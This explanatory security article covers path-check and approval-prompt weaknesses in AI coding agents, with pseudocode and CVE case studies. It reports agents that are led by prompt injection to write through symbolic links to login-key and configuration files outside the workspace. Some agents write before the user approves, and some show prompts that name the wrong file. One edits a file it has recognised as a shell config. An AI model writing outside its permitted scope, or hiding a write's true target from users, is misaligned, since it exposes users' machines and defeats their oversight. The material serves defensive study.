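# Path resolution and write-approval weaknesses in AI coding agents

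## How does a coding agent decide which files it may write?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor editor. All three can run on a developer's own computer, among the developer's files. Users rely on the agent to keep its changes inside the workspace, which is the project folder it works in, and to ask before it makes a risky change. Both safeguards depend on the agent program correctly identifying the file that a write will reach. But a path is only a name for a file, and the operating system may follow that name to a different location from the one the program checked.

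### One edit from start to finish

Suppose Ana starts an agent in the folder `/home/ana/recipes` and asks it to correct a spelling mistake in `soup.txt`. The model cannot open the file directly, so it produces a tool call, a short structured message that names one of the agent's functions and supplies the arguments. Here, the message names the edit function and gives the path `soup.txt`, the old text and the new text. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that the model only requests a tool, and the tool then carries out the action. The agent runs its checks after the model requests the tool and before the tool acts.

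In Claude Code the first of them are hooks, scripts that a user or an organisation installs to inspect tool calls. A hook can refuse a call, but according to Anthropic, the deny and ask rules that follow still apply to a call that a hook approves. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule forces an approval prompt (the dialog in which the agent asks the user to allow one action), and an allow rule lets the call through without a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The surrounding program applies these rules without involving the model, so an instruction in Ana's request or in the project's instruction file may change what the model attempts, but not what the program permits.

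Where no rule matches, the defaults apply. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent has access to the directory where the user launched it and any others the user adds. In the standard mode, the agent can read files there without approval but needs approval to edit them. If Ana chooses not to be asked again about file edits, that approval lasts until the session ends, whereas the same choice for a shell command can persist for the whole project. In the Claude Code extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the prompt shows the original and proposed text side by side. Anthropic says Ana can accept, reject or alter the proposed text.

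Then the file tool (the agent's built-in function for reading or editing a file) asks the operating system to open the path. The operating system checks whether Ana's account may write to the file, not whether the file is in the workspace. Because the agent runs under her account, it can write to her recipes, her shell configuration and her login keys. Unless a sandbox is in force, only the agent program's own check restricts writes to the project folder.

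### Paths, links and the files they lead to

The operating system follows a path one component at a time, and two dots mean a step up to the parent folder. The path `/home/ana/recipes/../lists/shopping.txt` therefore leads to a file in `/home/ana/lists`, outside the workspace, even though it begins with the workspace's path.

A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects any program that opens it to another path. Suppose Ana keeps her shopping list in `/home/ana/lists/shopping.txt` and has put a symbolic link to it, also called `shopping.txt`, in her recipes folder. The path `/home/ana/recipes/shopping.txt` contains no `..` and looks like any other file in the project, but anything a program writes there goes to the file in `lists`. A link can also point to a folder, and it then redirects every path that passes through it.

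The resolved path is the location a path leads to after the system has followed every link and parent-directory step. For the shopping list, it is `/home/ana/lists/shopping.txt`, which is outside the workspace. Teaching slides from UT Austin state that "A path string is not a filesystem boundary" and tell students to resolve a path before testing whether the result is inside the permitted folder.

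Hard links are harder to handle because they have no target to follow. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same stored file, and neither entry is the original. If `recipes/budget.txt` and `lists/budget.txt` are two such entries, resolving the first returns a location inside the workspace, but editing the file in place also changes what appears in `lists`. The file system counts each file's names, so a program can tell when there is more than one, but it can't find the other names from the count. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype confinement system for coding agents that holds any read of such a file for human approval, because rules based on names cannot be trusted for it. Letter case causes a similar but smaller problem. The default file system on macOS treats `Soup.txt` and `soup.txt` as one file, so a rule for one spelling has to cover the other.

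Commey describes all of these cases as a check that approves a name, followed by a step that maps the name to an object, the thing actually affected. For a file edit, the name is the text of the path and the object is the file that the operating system opens. The same gap can occur with commands and approval prompts. A command line is a name for whatever behaviour its options select, and an approval prompt may describe one file while the write changes another. In the GhostApproval study, six assistants wrote through a link and displayed only the link's name.

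Unix programmers have known the file version of this problem for decades. In the classic case, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user can replace the file with a link. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or a check-to-use race.

When a path runs through a symbolic link, Claude Code's documentation says the program checks its rules against both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If the requested path is itself a link, the edit tool refuses the request and directs the model to the target. In the example, the model would have to ask again for `/home/ana/lists/shopping.txt` by its real location, and Claude Code would then treat the file as outside the workspace.

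A write can still pass through a link if a folder higher up the path is a link, or if a shell command does the writing. If such a write would land outside the working directories, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically does not accept it, and the prompt shows the resolved path. If the links form a loop, the file tools refuse the path. When a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location. This is meant to prevent the race described above.

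### Trust, modes and prompts

Several other layers can stop a write before or after the path check. The outermost is workspace trust, a one-time confirmation that the user trusts a folder's contents. Microsoft introduced it in VS Code 1.57 in June 2021, before today's coding agents existed. Microsoft explained in *Workspace Trust* (2021) that the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the person opening the folder often can.

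By default, VS Code now opens a new folder in Restricted Mode until the user grants trust. That mode disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, extensions and some project settings. Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, also lists AI agents, so VS Code's agents write nothing in an untrusted folder. Once the user grants trust, this layer does not restrict individual writes, and trust in a parent folder extends to every folder beneath it.

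Other products use the idea less strictly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the directory, depending on the setup. Cursor's *Agent Security* says the editor supports workspace trust but turns it off by default. Restricted Mode breaks Cursor's AI features, and the company advises people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead.

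Inside a trusted folder, the permission mode determines how often the user sees a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. Manual mode prompts the user before most edits, commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and common file commands within the working directories without a prompt. In plan mode, Claude researches and proposes changes without editing. Another mode blocks everything the user has not approved in advance. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, though deny rules still apply, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. In the other modes, writes to protected paths such as `.git` and `.claude`, which hold settings that other software uses, are not automatically approved, except in plan-mode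 sessions where the user has made bypass mode available.

Coding agents no longer usually show the prompt that Ana saw in the worked example. Claude Code starts in auto mode by default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic says that in this mode the agent edits most workspace files without asking. Cursor's agent now also edits workspace files without approval, except configuration files, and saves the changes to disk immediately.

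Cursor's *Run Modes* describes modes that control shell commands, web fetches and calls to external tools. Auto-review sends doubtful calls to a classifier, Allowlist runs what the user has listed, and Run Everything never asks for approval. Cursor deprecated its Ask Every Time mode on May 22, 2026, and a week later shipped Auto-review as the recommended default. A separate setting, External-File Protection, prevents the agent from automatically creating, changing or deleting files outside the workspace. Cursor calls the run modes best-effort guardrails and does not present them as a hard security boundary.

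Codex's Auto preset makes a similar division. The agent edits files and runs commands inside the workspace on its own, but asks before it edits anything outside or uses the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* argues that everyday, low-risk actions should meet no friction and riskier ones should stop for review. That seems sensible, since people who face constant prompts stop reading them, but it means that whether Ana is asked about a given edit depends on the program's judgement of what counts as inside the workspace.

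### What the sandbox covers

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process may read, write or reach. Unlike the other layers, it applies when the process tries to open a file, after the operating system has followed any symbolic links, so a link with an innocent-looking name doesn't bypass the limits. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action may run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines which resources a process can reach when it runs.

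A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, and in several products the agent program runs outside. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the agent's shell commands and any processes they start. Anthropic states that the file tools run outside the sandbox, as do hooks and the local servers that supply extra tools. The sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. If it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, although an administrator can make the program exit instead. VS Code's agent sandbox also covers only shell commands and their child processes, while the built-in file tools follow Microsoft's permission checks and review flow.

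The model can therefore change the same file in two ways. If it corrects `soup.txt` with the edit tool, the agent program's own path check keeps the write in the folder. If it uses a shell command instead, an active sandbox applies as well. The University of Vermont warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. According to Anthropic, a user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure to bring the file tools inside an operating-system boundary.

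Codex appears to be built differently. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox applies to spawned commands and "not just to Codex's built-in file operations", which implies that both have the same limits. The sandbox is on by default. Its default policy allows writes in the workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, but makes certain folders inside it read-only, among them `.git`. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Users can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or remove both with a single option that OpenAI labels dangerous.

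### Who the attacker is

The attacker controls material that Ana's agent will read, such as a repository, a software dependency or a web page, but has no account on her machine. The attack works through prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if the user had written it. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, assumes two such attackers. One can place files in the workspace but cannot reach anything beyond it. The other is outside the machine and waits for the user or the agent to fetch hostile content.

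Lee and colleagues concede that the first assumption sounds strong, but a legitimate project can contain malicious files if it includes a third party's module. All eight agents also kept rule files in the workspace, which hold standing instructions for the model, and seven inserted them into the model's input without notifying the user.

The agent carries out the attack with the user's own privileges. The attacker needs no flaw in the operating system, which allows the write because Ana's account is writing to Ana's files. Her agent also makes the old Unix problem easier to exploit in one respect. A repository can contain symbolic links as well as text, so the same person may supply both the words that steer the model and the link that misleads the check. An agent that can run commands may also create the link itself. Commey goes further and assumes that the injection has succeeded completely,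 so the adversary controls the model, the agent program and any code it runs. This assumption is pessimistic but reasonable for judging confinement, because adaptive attackers continue to get past defences built into the model.

An agent can also write to the wrong place with no attacker involved, and the resulting edit looks the same on disk as one caused by an attack. Microsoft's guidance lists misunderstood intent separately from prompt injection, and Cursor's guidance lists hallucination alongside prompt injection. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory*, a user reported this kind of overreach, and the reply called it "an important security boundary issue".

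An ordinary check will often catch a confused model, which picks a wrong path more or less by accident, but an attacker can study the check and look for a path that it handles wrongly. The UT Austin slides describe rules that match the text of shell commands as guardrails against accidents that provide no security against "a determined subprocess". The same description applies to a path check that compares only text.

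## How can a path check pass one file while the write reaches another?

A path check must determine whether a write will land inside the workspace, and programmers can get it wrong in at least nine ways. Most of these errors are older than coding agents. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* reports one of them in new AI software and describes it as a classic. In the pseudocode below, `root` is the workspace folder, `resolve` returns the resolved path, and `inside` tests whether a path is in a folder.

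### Comparing the text of paths

Suppose Ana keeps last year's recipes in `/home/ana/recipes-old`, next to her workspace `/home/ana/recipes`. If the agent program only tests whether a requested path starts with the workspace's path, it will accept every file in the old folder, because `/home/ana/recipes-old/soup.txt` begins with the same seventeen characters. The program needs to compare whole folder names instead:

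```
faulty:   text(path) starts with text(root)
correct:  components(path) starts with components(root)
```

Here `components` splits a path at its slashes, so `recipes` and `recipes-old` are different names. `inside` works the same way in the rest of the pseudocode.

Anthropic shipped the faulty version in two products. One was its Filesystem MCP server, a small program that gives Claude Desktop and similar applications access to files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The user lists the directories that the server may touch. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, published by the security company Cymulate, explains that the server tested only whether a requested path began with the text of a listed one. The flaw is CVE-2025-53110 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Beber reported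 it on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 2025.7.1 as the version to install (*GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w*, 2025). The Embrace The Red author had found the same error independently and reported it in June, when Anthropic was already tracking it.

The other product was Claude Code. According to OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), which covers CVE-2025-54794, the program matched path prefixes when it should have compared resolved paths. Beber reported this flaw too, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111. To exploit it, an attacker needed a folder whose name began with the workspace's name and a way to get untrusted text into the model's context. The folder requirement is often easy to meet, since many developers keep a backup or older copy beside a project.

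While Beber was testing the MCP server, it let Claude read a folder that was not on the list of permitted folders. Claude then noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability.

Comparing whole folder names does not help against parent-directory steps, since a path can start with the right folders and then step out of them. The program therefore has to resolve the path before it compares anything:

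```
faulty:   inside(path, root)
correct:  inside(resolve(path), root)
```

Some programs simplify a path as text, cancelling each `..` against the folder name before it. This works only if that folder is not a symbolic link. Suppose `desserts` in Ana's workspace is a link to `/home/ana/shared/desserts`, and the model asks for `desserts/../menu.txt`. The simplified path seems to lead to `menu.txt` in the workspace, but Linux and macOS follow the link first and then go up from its target, so they open `/home/ana/shared/menu.txt`. The function that resolves the path has to check the disk for links, as the operating system will.

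### Links at the end of a path and in the middle

When the last component of a path is a link, like Ana's `shopping.txt`, tidying the text can't reveal it. The program must resolve the link, test the result, and then open that result instead of the text it started with:

```
faulty:   if inside(tidy(path), root): open(path)
correct:  real = resolve(path)
          if inside(real, root): open(real)
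```

JFrog's *Codex CLI Symlink Arbitrary File Overwrite* (2025) describes CVE-2025-55345, a flaw in OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, before version 0.12.0. In the mode that is supposed to limit writes to the workspace, Codex followed symbolic links out of the current folder and overwrote the files they pointed to. JFrog rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 because someone who can overwrite an arbitrary file can often get code to run. An operating-system limit would normally apply to the link's target, so the write presumably took a route that the sandbox did not cover. Links can also bypass rules that deny access to their targets, as happened in an early Claude Code flaw recorded in OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025).

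Programmers who check for symbolic links sometimes miss them because the common test examines only the last component of the path. If a folder higher up is the link, the last component is an ordinary file and the test passes.

```
faulty:   if last component of path is a link: refuse
correct:  real = resolve(path)        # follows links in every component
          if not inside(real, root): refuse
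```

In CVE-2026-39861, two of Claude Code's safeguards failed together because of a symbolic link among a file's parent folders. The sandbox stopped shell commands from writing outside the workspace, but it let them create a link inside the workspace that pointed elsewhere. According to *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), when Claude Code then wrote to a path beneath such a link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and changed a file outside the workspace without asking the user.

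Neither process could have done this alone. The sandboxed command could create the link but not write through it, and the file-writing process, which could reach the whole disk, would not have written outside the workspace without the link. Someone testing either process separately could have found it sound. According to NVD, reliable exploitation also required prompt injection to get the sandboxed command to run. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64.

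A related problem appeared later in Claude Code's handling of Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. According to NVD, an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder by combining link manipulation with code that Git runs during worktree operations. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

### Files that do not exist yet

Agents often create new files, but the standard functions for resolving a path return an error if any part of it is missing. The programmer therefore has to write a separate rule for new files, which is easy to get wrong.

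The Filesystem MCP server's other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, let a link pass the path check even when its target lay outside the permitted directories. The server resolved the link and raised an error, but the same error handler also dealt with the harmless case of a missing file. The handler treated the file as new in both cases and checked the folder containing the requested name. If that folder was permitted, it returned the original path, which still led to the forbidden target.

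```
faulty:   try:
              real = resolve(path)
              if not inside(real, root): raise error
              return real
          on any error:
              if inside(resolve(parent(path)), root): return path

correct:  existing, missing = split path at the first entry not on disk
          if missing contains "..": refuse
          real = resolve(existing) + missing      # any error: refuse
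          if not inside(real, root): refuse
```

Beber considers this flaw more severe than the prefix error because a link can lead anywhere on the disk, while the prefix error exposed only folders with similar names. OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) lists the same patched version for both flaws.

A correct check resolves as much of the path as exists and appends the rest as plain text. Commey's prototype confinement system uses this rule and also forbids parent-directory steps in the missing part. If a symbolic link exists but its target does not, the standard functions report the path as missing. If the program then treats the path as a new file in the workspace, the operating system may follow the link and create the file at the link's target. The check must therefore treat a name as missing only when the folder has no entry of that name, not even a link.

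Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, had the opposite problem. Adib234 (2026), in *fix(core): resolve symlinks for non-existent paths during validation*, proposed code change 21486, reports that the agent refused to create new files in a permitted folder if the folder was reached through a link. The agent could not resolve the path of a file that did not exist yet, so it fell back to the unresolved path, which did not match the fully resolved project folder. The proposed fix was to resolve the parent folders one after another until one exists. Adib234 closed the proposal unmerged on the day it opened.

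A wrongful refusal puts no file at risk, though it may tempt developers to loosen the check. It also shows that a program that resolves the requested path must resolve the workspace folder too, so that it compares both in the same form.

### Letter case and hard links

A program may also use paths to protect particular files inside the workspace. Cursor, for instance, asks for confirmation before the agent changes certain configuration files, since they determine which programs the editor starts. Version 1.6.23 and earlier recognised those files by exact spelling, including letter case. The default file systems on Windows and macOS ignore case, so a path with different capitals reached the same file without triggering the confirmation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), an entry in another public vulnerability database, warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to change the configuration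 and so run code.

```
faulty:   if path in protected_files: ask
correct:  if lowercase(resolve(path)) in lowercase(protected_files): ask
```

Lakera, the security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, adds that a redundant single-dot step in the path had the same effect. The check had therefore normalised neither the path's text nor its case. Cursor 1.7 normalises both. Cursor's command-line agent had the same error, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) appeared on the same day, when the developers had written the fix but not released it.

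This repair only required the program to recognise that two spellings referred to the same file. Lakera concludes that guardrails should judge an action's intent instead of its syntax, which may be worthwhile for other reasons but wasn't needed here.

Resolving the path does not fully solve the problem. On macOS, the resolving function returns each existing name with the capitals stored on disk, so the capitals in a request don't matter for files that already exist. A new file has no stored spelling, and Commey found that this left a gap in the prototype. A request to create an editor configuration file with unusual capitals matched no protective rule, and the editor would later have opened the file under its normal name. The repaired prototype ignores case in every rule.

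A rule that protects files can safely ignore case, because at worst the user sees an unnecessary prompt. But a workspace boundary check that ignores case may accept a path outside the workspace, because `Recipes` and `recipes` can be separate folders on a disk that distinguishes case, as Linux disks usually do.

Resolution can't detect a hard link, so the program also has to count the file's names:

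```
faulty:   if inside(resolve(path), root): allow
correct:  real = resolve(path)
          if not inside(real, root): refuse
          if real is a regular file with more than one name: ask
```

The check on the number of names has to cover every way the agent can reach the file. Commey's file tool held files with several names for review, but a program started by the agent could still read a protected file through its other name, because the sandbox rules matched only names. The prototype now refuses to start any program while the workspace contains a file with several names. This also blocks harmless work, since Git may use hard links to save space when it clones a repository from elsewhere on the same disk. The search for these files takes longer as the project grows.

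Hard links are probably less useful to an attacker than symbolic links. Git repositories can carry symbolic links but not hard links, so someone has to create the hard link on the machine or deliver it another way, such as in an archive.

### The wrong folder as the boundary

All of these checks compare a path with `root`, so they give wrong answers if `root` is wrong. When a model requests a command, it may also specify the folder to run it in. Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use that folder as the one where the sandbox allowed writes. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that the folder could be outside the one where the user started the session.

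```
faulty:   root = folder named in the tool call
correct:  root = resolve(folder where the user started the session)
```

The operating system enforced Codex's limits correctly, but around a folder that the model had chosen. An attacker who could steer the model could therefore move the boundary and write files or run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The separate restriction on network access still applied. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has resolved and validated the boundary from the folder where the user started. The model may still ask to work in another folder, but doing so no longer widens its permissions.

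### Changes between the check and the write

Even a program that resolves every path correctly can write to the wrong file if what the path points to changes between the check and the write (a check-to-use race). In a coding agent, a background process that an earlier command left running might make that change.

```
faulty:   real = resolve(path)
          if inside(real, root): open(real)

correct:  real = resolve(path)
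          if not inside(real, root): refuse
          open root
          for each name on the way from root to real:
              open it from the folder just opened; if it is a link, refuse
```

The faulty version gives a path to the operating system, which looks up every folder in it again. The correct version opens each folder along the path and keeps it open, using calls that operating systems provide for this purpose. Another process can then rename a folder or replace it with a link without changing which folder the program has open.

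Commey discovered this race in the prototype's own code. The program refused a link in the last component of the path but looked up the parent folders by name, so a leftover process could replace one of them with a link after the check. Commey then tested two defences, opening the path folder by folder and forbidding the agent's programs to start further processes. The swap succeeded in all ten trials without either defence, and either one alone stopped it in all ten. Because the sample is small and the attack was scripted, these results don't show how often such races occur in practice.

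Agents also face a slower version of the race, between one tool call and the next. An agent reads a file or a calendar, chooses its next step, and then acts as though nothing has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark to study this. They took 97 tasks from an existing test suite that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled these by hand and found 56 in which a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in the meantime.

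That proportion is high, but it measures opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Many ordinary tasks involve looking something up and then acting on it, and usually nobody interferes in between.

The defences had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14 per cent in the model's own plans. Merging two tool calls into one worked much better, because the model no longer had to run between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

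With all three defences, the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The same researchers had labelled 66 plans by hand and found 55 vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent. Perhaps they counted vulnerable runs with the monitor, which misses most cases.

Even a gap of 0.07 seconds between checking a path and writing to it gives a background process ample time to swap a folder for a link, so a shorter gap makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, traces the problem to the lack of any way to check a page and act on it in one indivisible step. The page keeps changing while the model works out its next action, which can take several seconds. The study proposes another check just before the action, which reduces the risk. On a file system, a program can do better by opening the file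 first and then checking exactly what it has opened.

An agent's edit tool often provides a partial defence because the call contains the old text as well as the new. If someone has changed that passage since the model read it, the tool finds nothing to replace. But this checks only the content, so the edit can still succeed on a different file that contains the same text.

There is little research on these races. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, places only two papers in this category, one on agents in general and one on browser agents. Neither measures file races in a coding agent, so Commey's ten trials are more direct evidence about those races than either paper.

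### Six paths and three checks

The table applies three checks to paths that Ana's agent might request. The text check tests whether the path begins with `/home/ana/recipes`. The resolve-once check finds the resolved path, compares whole folder names, and then opens the result by name. The check at opening resolves and compares the path in the same way, but then opens each folder along it in turn before opening the file, and refuses links. Ana's home folder now has a symbolic link, `kitchen`, that points to `recipes`. While the agent is working, another process also replaces the folder `drafts` with a link to `lists`.

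| Requested path | Where the write would land | Text check | Resolve-once check | Check at opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/recipes-old/soup.txt` | In the neighbouring folder | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/recipes/../lists/shopping.txt` | In `lists` | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/recipes/shopping.txt` | In `lists`, through a symbolic link | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
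| `/home/ana/kitchen/soup.txt` | In the workspace | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| `/home/ana/recipes/drafts/cake.txt` | In `lists`, if the swap follows the check | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/recipes/budget.txt` | In the workspace and in `lists`, through a hard link | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The text check is wrong about every path, including the `kitchen` one, which it refuses even though the file is in the workspace. Resolving the path once corrects the first four rows but fails on `drafts/cake.txt`, because the folder was replaced with a link after the program resolved the path. The check at opening finds the new link and blocks the write. Only `budget.txt` gets past all three checks, so the program has to count that file's names and ask Ana.

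### Why one flaw can have two severity scores

Advisories usually rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to take part, and a formula turns the answers into a score. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists CVE-2026-39861, the Claude Code flaw that involved a sandboxed and an unsandboxed process, at 10.0 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0.

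The change of version explains only part of the difference. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-39861* (2026) shows that the scores also came from different assessors. NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, gave the 10.0, and GitHub gave the 7.7. NIST judged that no user had to take part and that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, while GitHub judged that a user had to take part passively and that no other system was affected.

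With GitHub's answers on those two points, version 3.1 would give 8.8, the score NIST gave Cursor's command-line flaw for the same combination of answers. So roughly 1.2 of the 2.3 points come from the assessors' disagreement and 1.1 from the new version. Much of that 1.1 probably comes from "Attack Requirements", a question added in version 4.0. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from the non-profit that owns the system, defines these as conditions that the attack depends on but that nobody put there as a defence, such as a race the attacker must win. GitHub judged that the Claude Code flaw had such requirements. It found none for Codex's wrong-root flaw, which scored 8.6 under the same version even though GitHub judged that the attacker needed some privileges.

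Both assessments of the Claude Code flaw are questionable. NIST recorded no user participation, which is hard to defend because FIRST counts participation as passive when a user merely runs an application that then calls something malicious. A developer who starts an agent on a hostile project fits that definition. GitHub recorded no effect on any other system, which seems too lenient for a flaw that let writes escape a sandbox and reach the rest of the machine.

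Assessors disagree within one version of CVSS too. Under 3.1, GitHub gave Cursor's letter-case flaw 8.0 or 8.1, depending on the copy of the record, and NIST gave it 9.8. This time GitHub judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, and NIST did not. Equal scores can be just as uninformative. OSV lists both Filesystem MCP server flaws at 7.3, although one exposed folders with similar names and the other exposed the whole disk.

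## What does a person approve when the prompt names the wrong file?

When a path check cannot settle a case, as with Ana's `budget.txt`, the agent program asks the user. Her answer protects her files only if the approval prompt identifies the file that will change, the program waits for her answer before it writes, and it asks again if the file or the command changes after she answers. Coding agents have violated each of these conditions. Experiments also suggest that many people would approve a harmful request even if the prompt described it correctly.

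### Six agents and one disguised link

The best-documented cases come from *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz tested six coding agents in workspaces that contained a symbolic link with the name of an ordinary settings file. The link pointed to a sensitive file outside the workspace, and the repository contained instructions to update the settings. Amazon Q Developer, Augment, Claude Code, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf all followed the link. In the most serious cases, the target file listed the keys accepted for logging in to the user's machine, so an attacker could have added a key and connected without a password.

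Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval before writing but displayed the link's name. Claude Code asked whether to edit the settings file. Cursor showed the change under the link's path in its diff view, which compares the new text with the old. When the user clicked Accept, Cursor followed the link and wrote to its target. Antigravity's dialog also showed the link's path instead of the resolved path.

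In Ana's case, such a prompt would name `shopping.txt` in her recipes folder while the program was about to change the file in `lists`. She made that link herself and knows where it leads, but she would have no reason to suspect a link in a repository she has just downloaded. The diff view gives her one other chance to notice the problem, because it shows the text of the change. If she recognises a login key, she may wonder why it belongs in a settings file. But she then has to work out the target from the content, even though the program could have displayed it.

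Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the user could decide. Amazon Q wrote to the disk and then offered an Undo button, and Windsurf showed Accept and Reject buttons when the new text was already in the file. Undoing an edit works well enough for a spelling correction in `soup.txt`, but it is a poor safeguard for a file that other software acts on. A new login key works as soon as it is on the disk, and removing it later does not reverse what an attacker did with it in the meantime.

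Cursor had a similar flaw a year earlier, CVE-2025-54135. According to the security company Tenable, a crafted message could lead the agent to change Cursor's global list of MCP servers before the user could reject the suggested edit. Cursor then immediately ran the command the edit had added.

Some products now deliberately write changes before the user reviews them, as Cursor does with workspace files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives version control as one reason for letting edits inside the project skip the classifier, since the user can review them afterwards. That is a fair argument for files in the repository, but version control does not track files elsewhere on the disk. If the path check mistakes an outside file for an inside one, the later review will miss the change too.

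Augment displayed no prompt before acting and no Undo button afterwards. When Wiz asked it about cloud credentials in the project, it followed a link to a file of fake credentials outside the workspace and reported in the chat that the project contained a key. In other tests, it changed the list of login keys and the user's command shell configuration.

### What the model had noticed

In three of the six products, the model had identified the link or its target. Amazon Q's model identified the link in its reasoning, but the write went ahead. Augment's model wrote in the chat that the supposed settings file "is actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a command shell) and then edited it. Claude Code's model identified a link to Claude's own settings file, but the prompt showed the user only the link's name.

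Wiz also attributes the same sentence about zsh to Claude Code, so one of the two attributions may be a mistake. The finding about Claude Code does not depend on that sentence, because the remark about Claude's settings file is a separate quotation. Anthropic says it shipped a link warning in version 2.1.32, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

The mismatch probably arises because the agent program builds the prompt from the tool call and has no reliable way to extract a warning from the model's reasoning, which is separate text. The program has to resolve the path itself rather than copy the model's remarks into the prompt, because an attacker who can steer the model can also influence what it writes about its own actions.

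Wiz classifies the misleading prompt as CWE-451 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software weakness. CWE-451 covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information, such as the target of a write. Following a link without checking it is a different type, CWE-61, and a product can have either weakness without the other. An agent that writes through a link without prompting the user has CWE-61 but no misleading prompt. An agent that resolves every path correctly but displays only the filename could still mislead a user about which of two files with the same name will change.

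The label clearly fits Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. It fits Windsurf more loosely, because a Reject button implies that the program has not yet acted. It does not fit Augment, which gave the user no information that could have been misleading. Correcting only the wording of the prompts would therefore have fixed three of the six products.

### A prompt that displays the command

In the GhostApproval cases, the model called a file tool, so the agent program had a path to resolve. Paths are harder to resolve when the model uses a shell command. *SymJack* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack in which the model requested a command that copied a file. The destination was a link to the agent's configuration, so the copy overwrote the configuration, and the agent ran a program named in the new version the next time it started. Adversa AI reported the attack on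 26 May in Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and Google's Gemini CLI (which it grouped with the Antigravity CLI). It added OpenAI's Codex CLI the next day.

The file tools in these products checked for sensitive paths, but shell commands did not go through those checks. A separate permission check looked at the text of the command, which named the link but not its target. The prompt then showed the user the exact text of the command, which gave a false impression of what the command would do.

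A wrong path is harder to correct in a command prompt than in an edit prompt, because an edit call has one field for the path. In a command, the program must work out which words are destinations, and a destination may be inside a script or depend on a value that the shell fills in later. Simple copy commands are easy enough to interpret, but a program that handles only those will still display misleading prompts for more complicated commands.

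Adversa AI found no warnings in Gemini CLI, Cursor, Grok Build or Codex. Copilot CLI warned about links that led outside the project, but it showed the link's own name or absolute path, not the target. It gave no warning if the target was inside the project.

Adversa AI reports that a later version of Claude Code displays the resolved path, and calls this the most valuable single repair. However, its comparison of versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 shows that the newer version did this inconsistently. For a configuration file in the project, the newer version warned the user but still showed the link's path. For the user's global configuration file, it showed the real path. For a private login key outside the workspace, the main prompt had no warning, and the key's folder appeared only in the option to allow access permanently, so a user who chose the ordinary "Yes" could easily have missed it.

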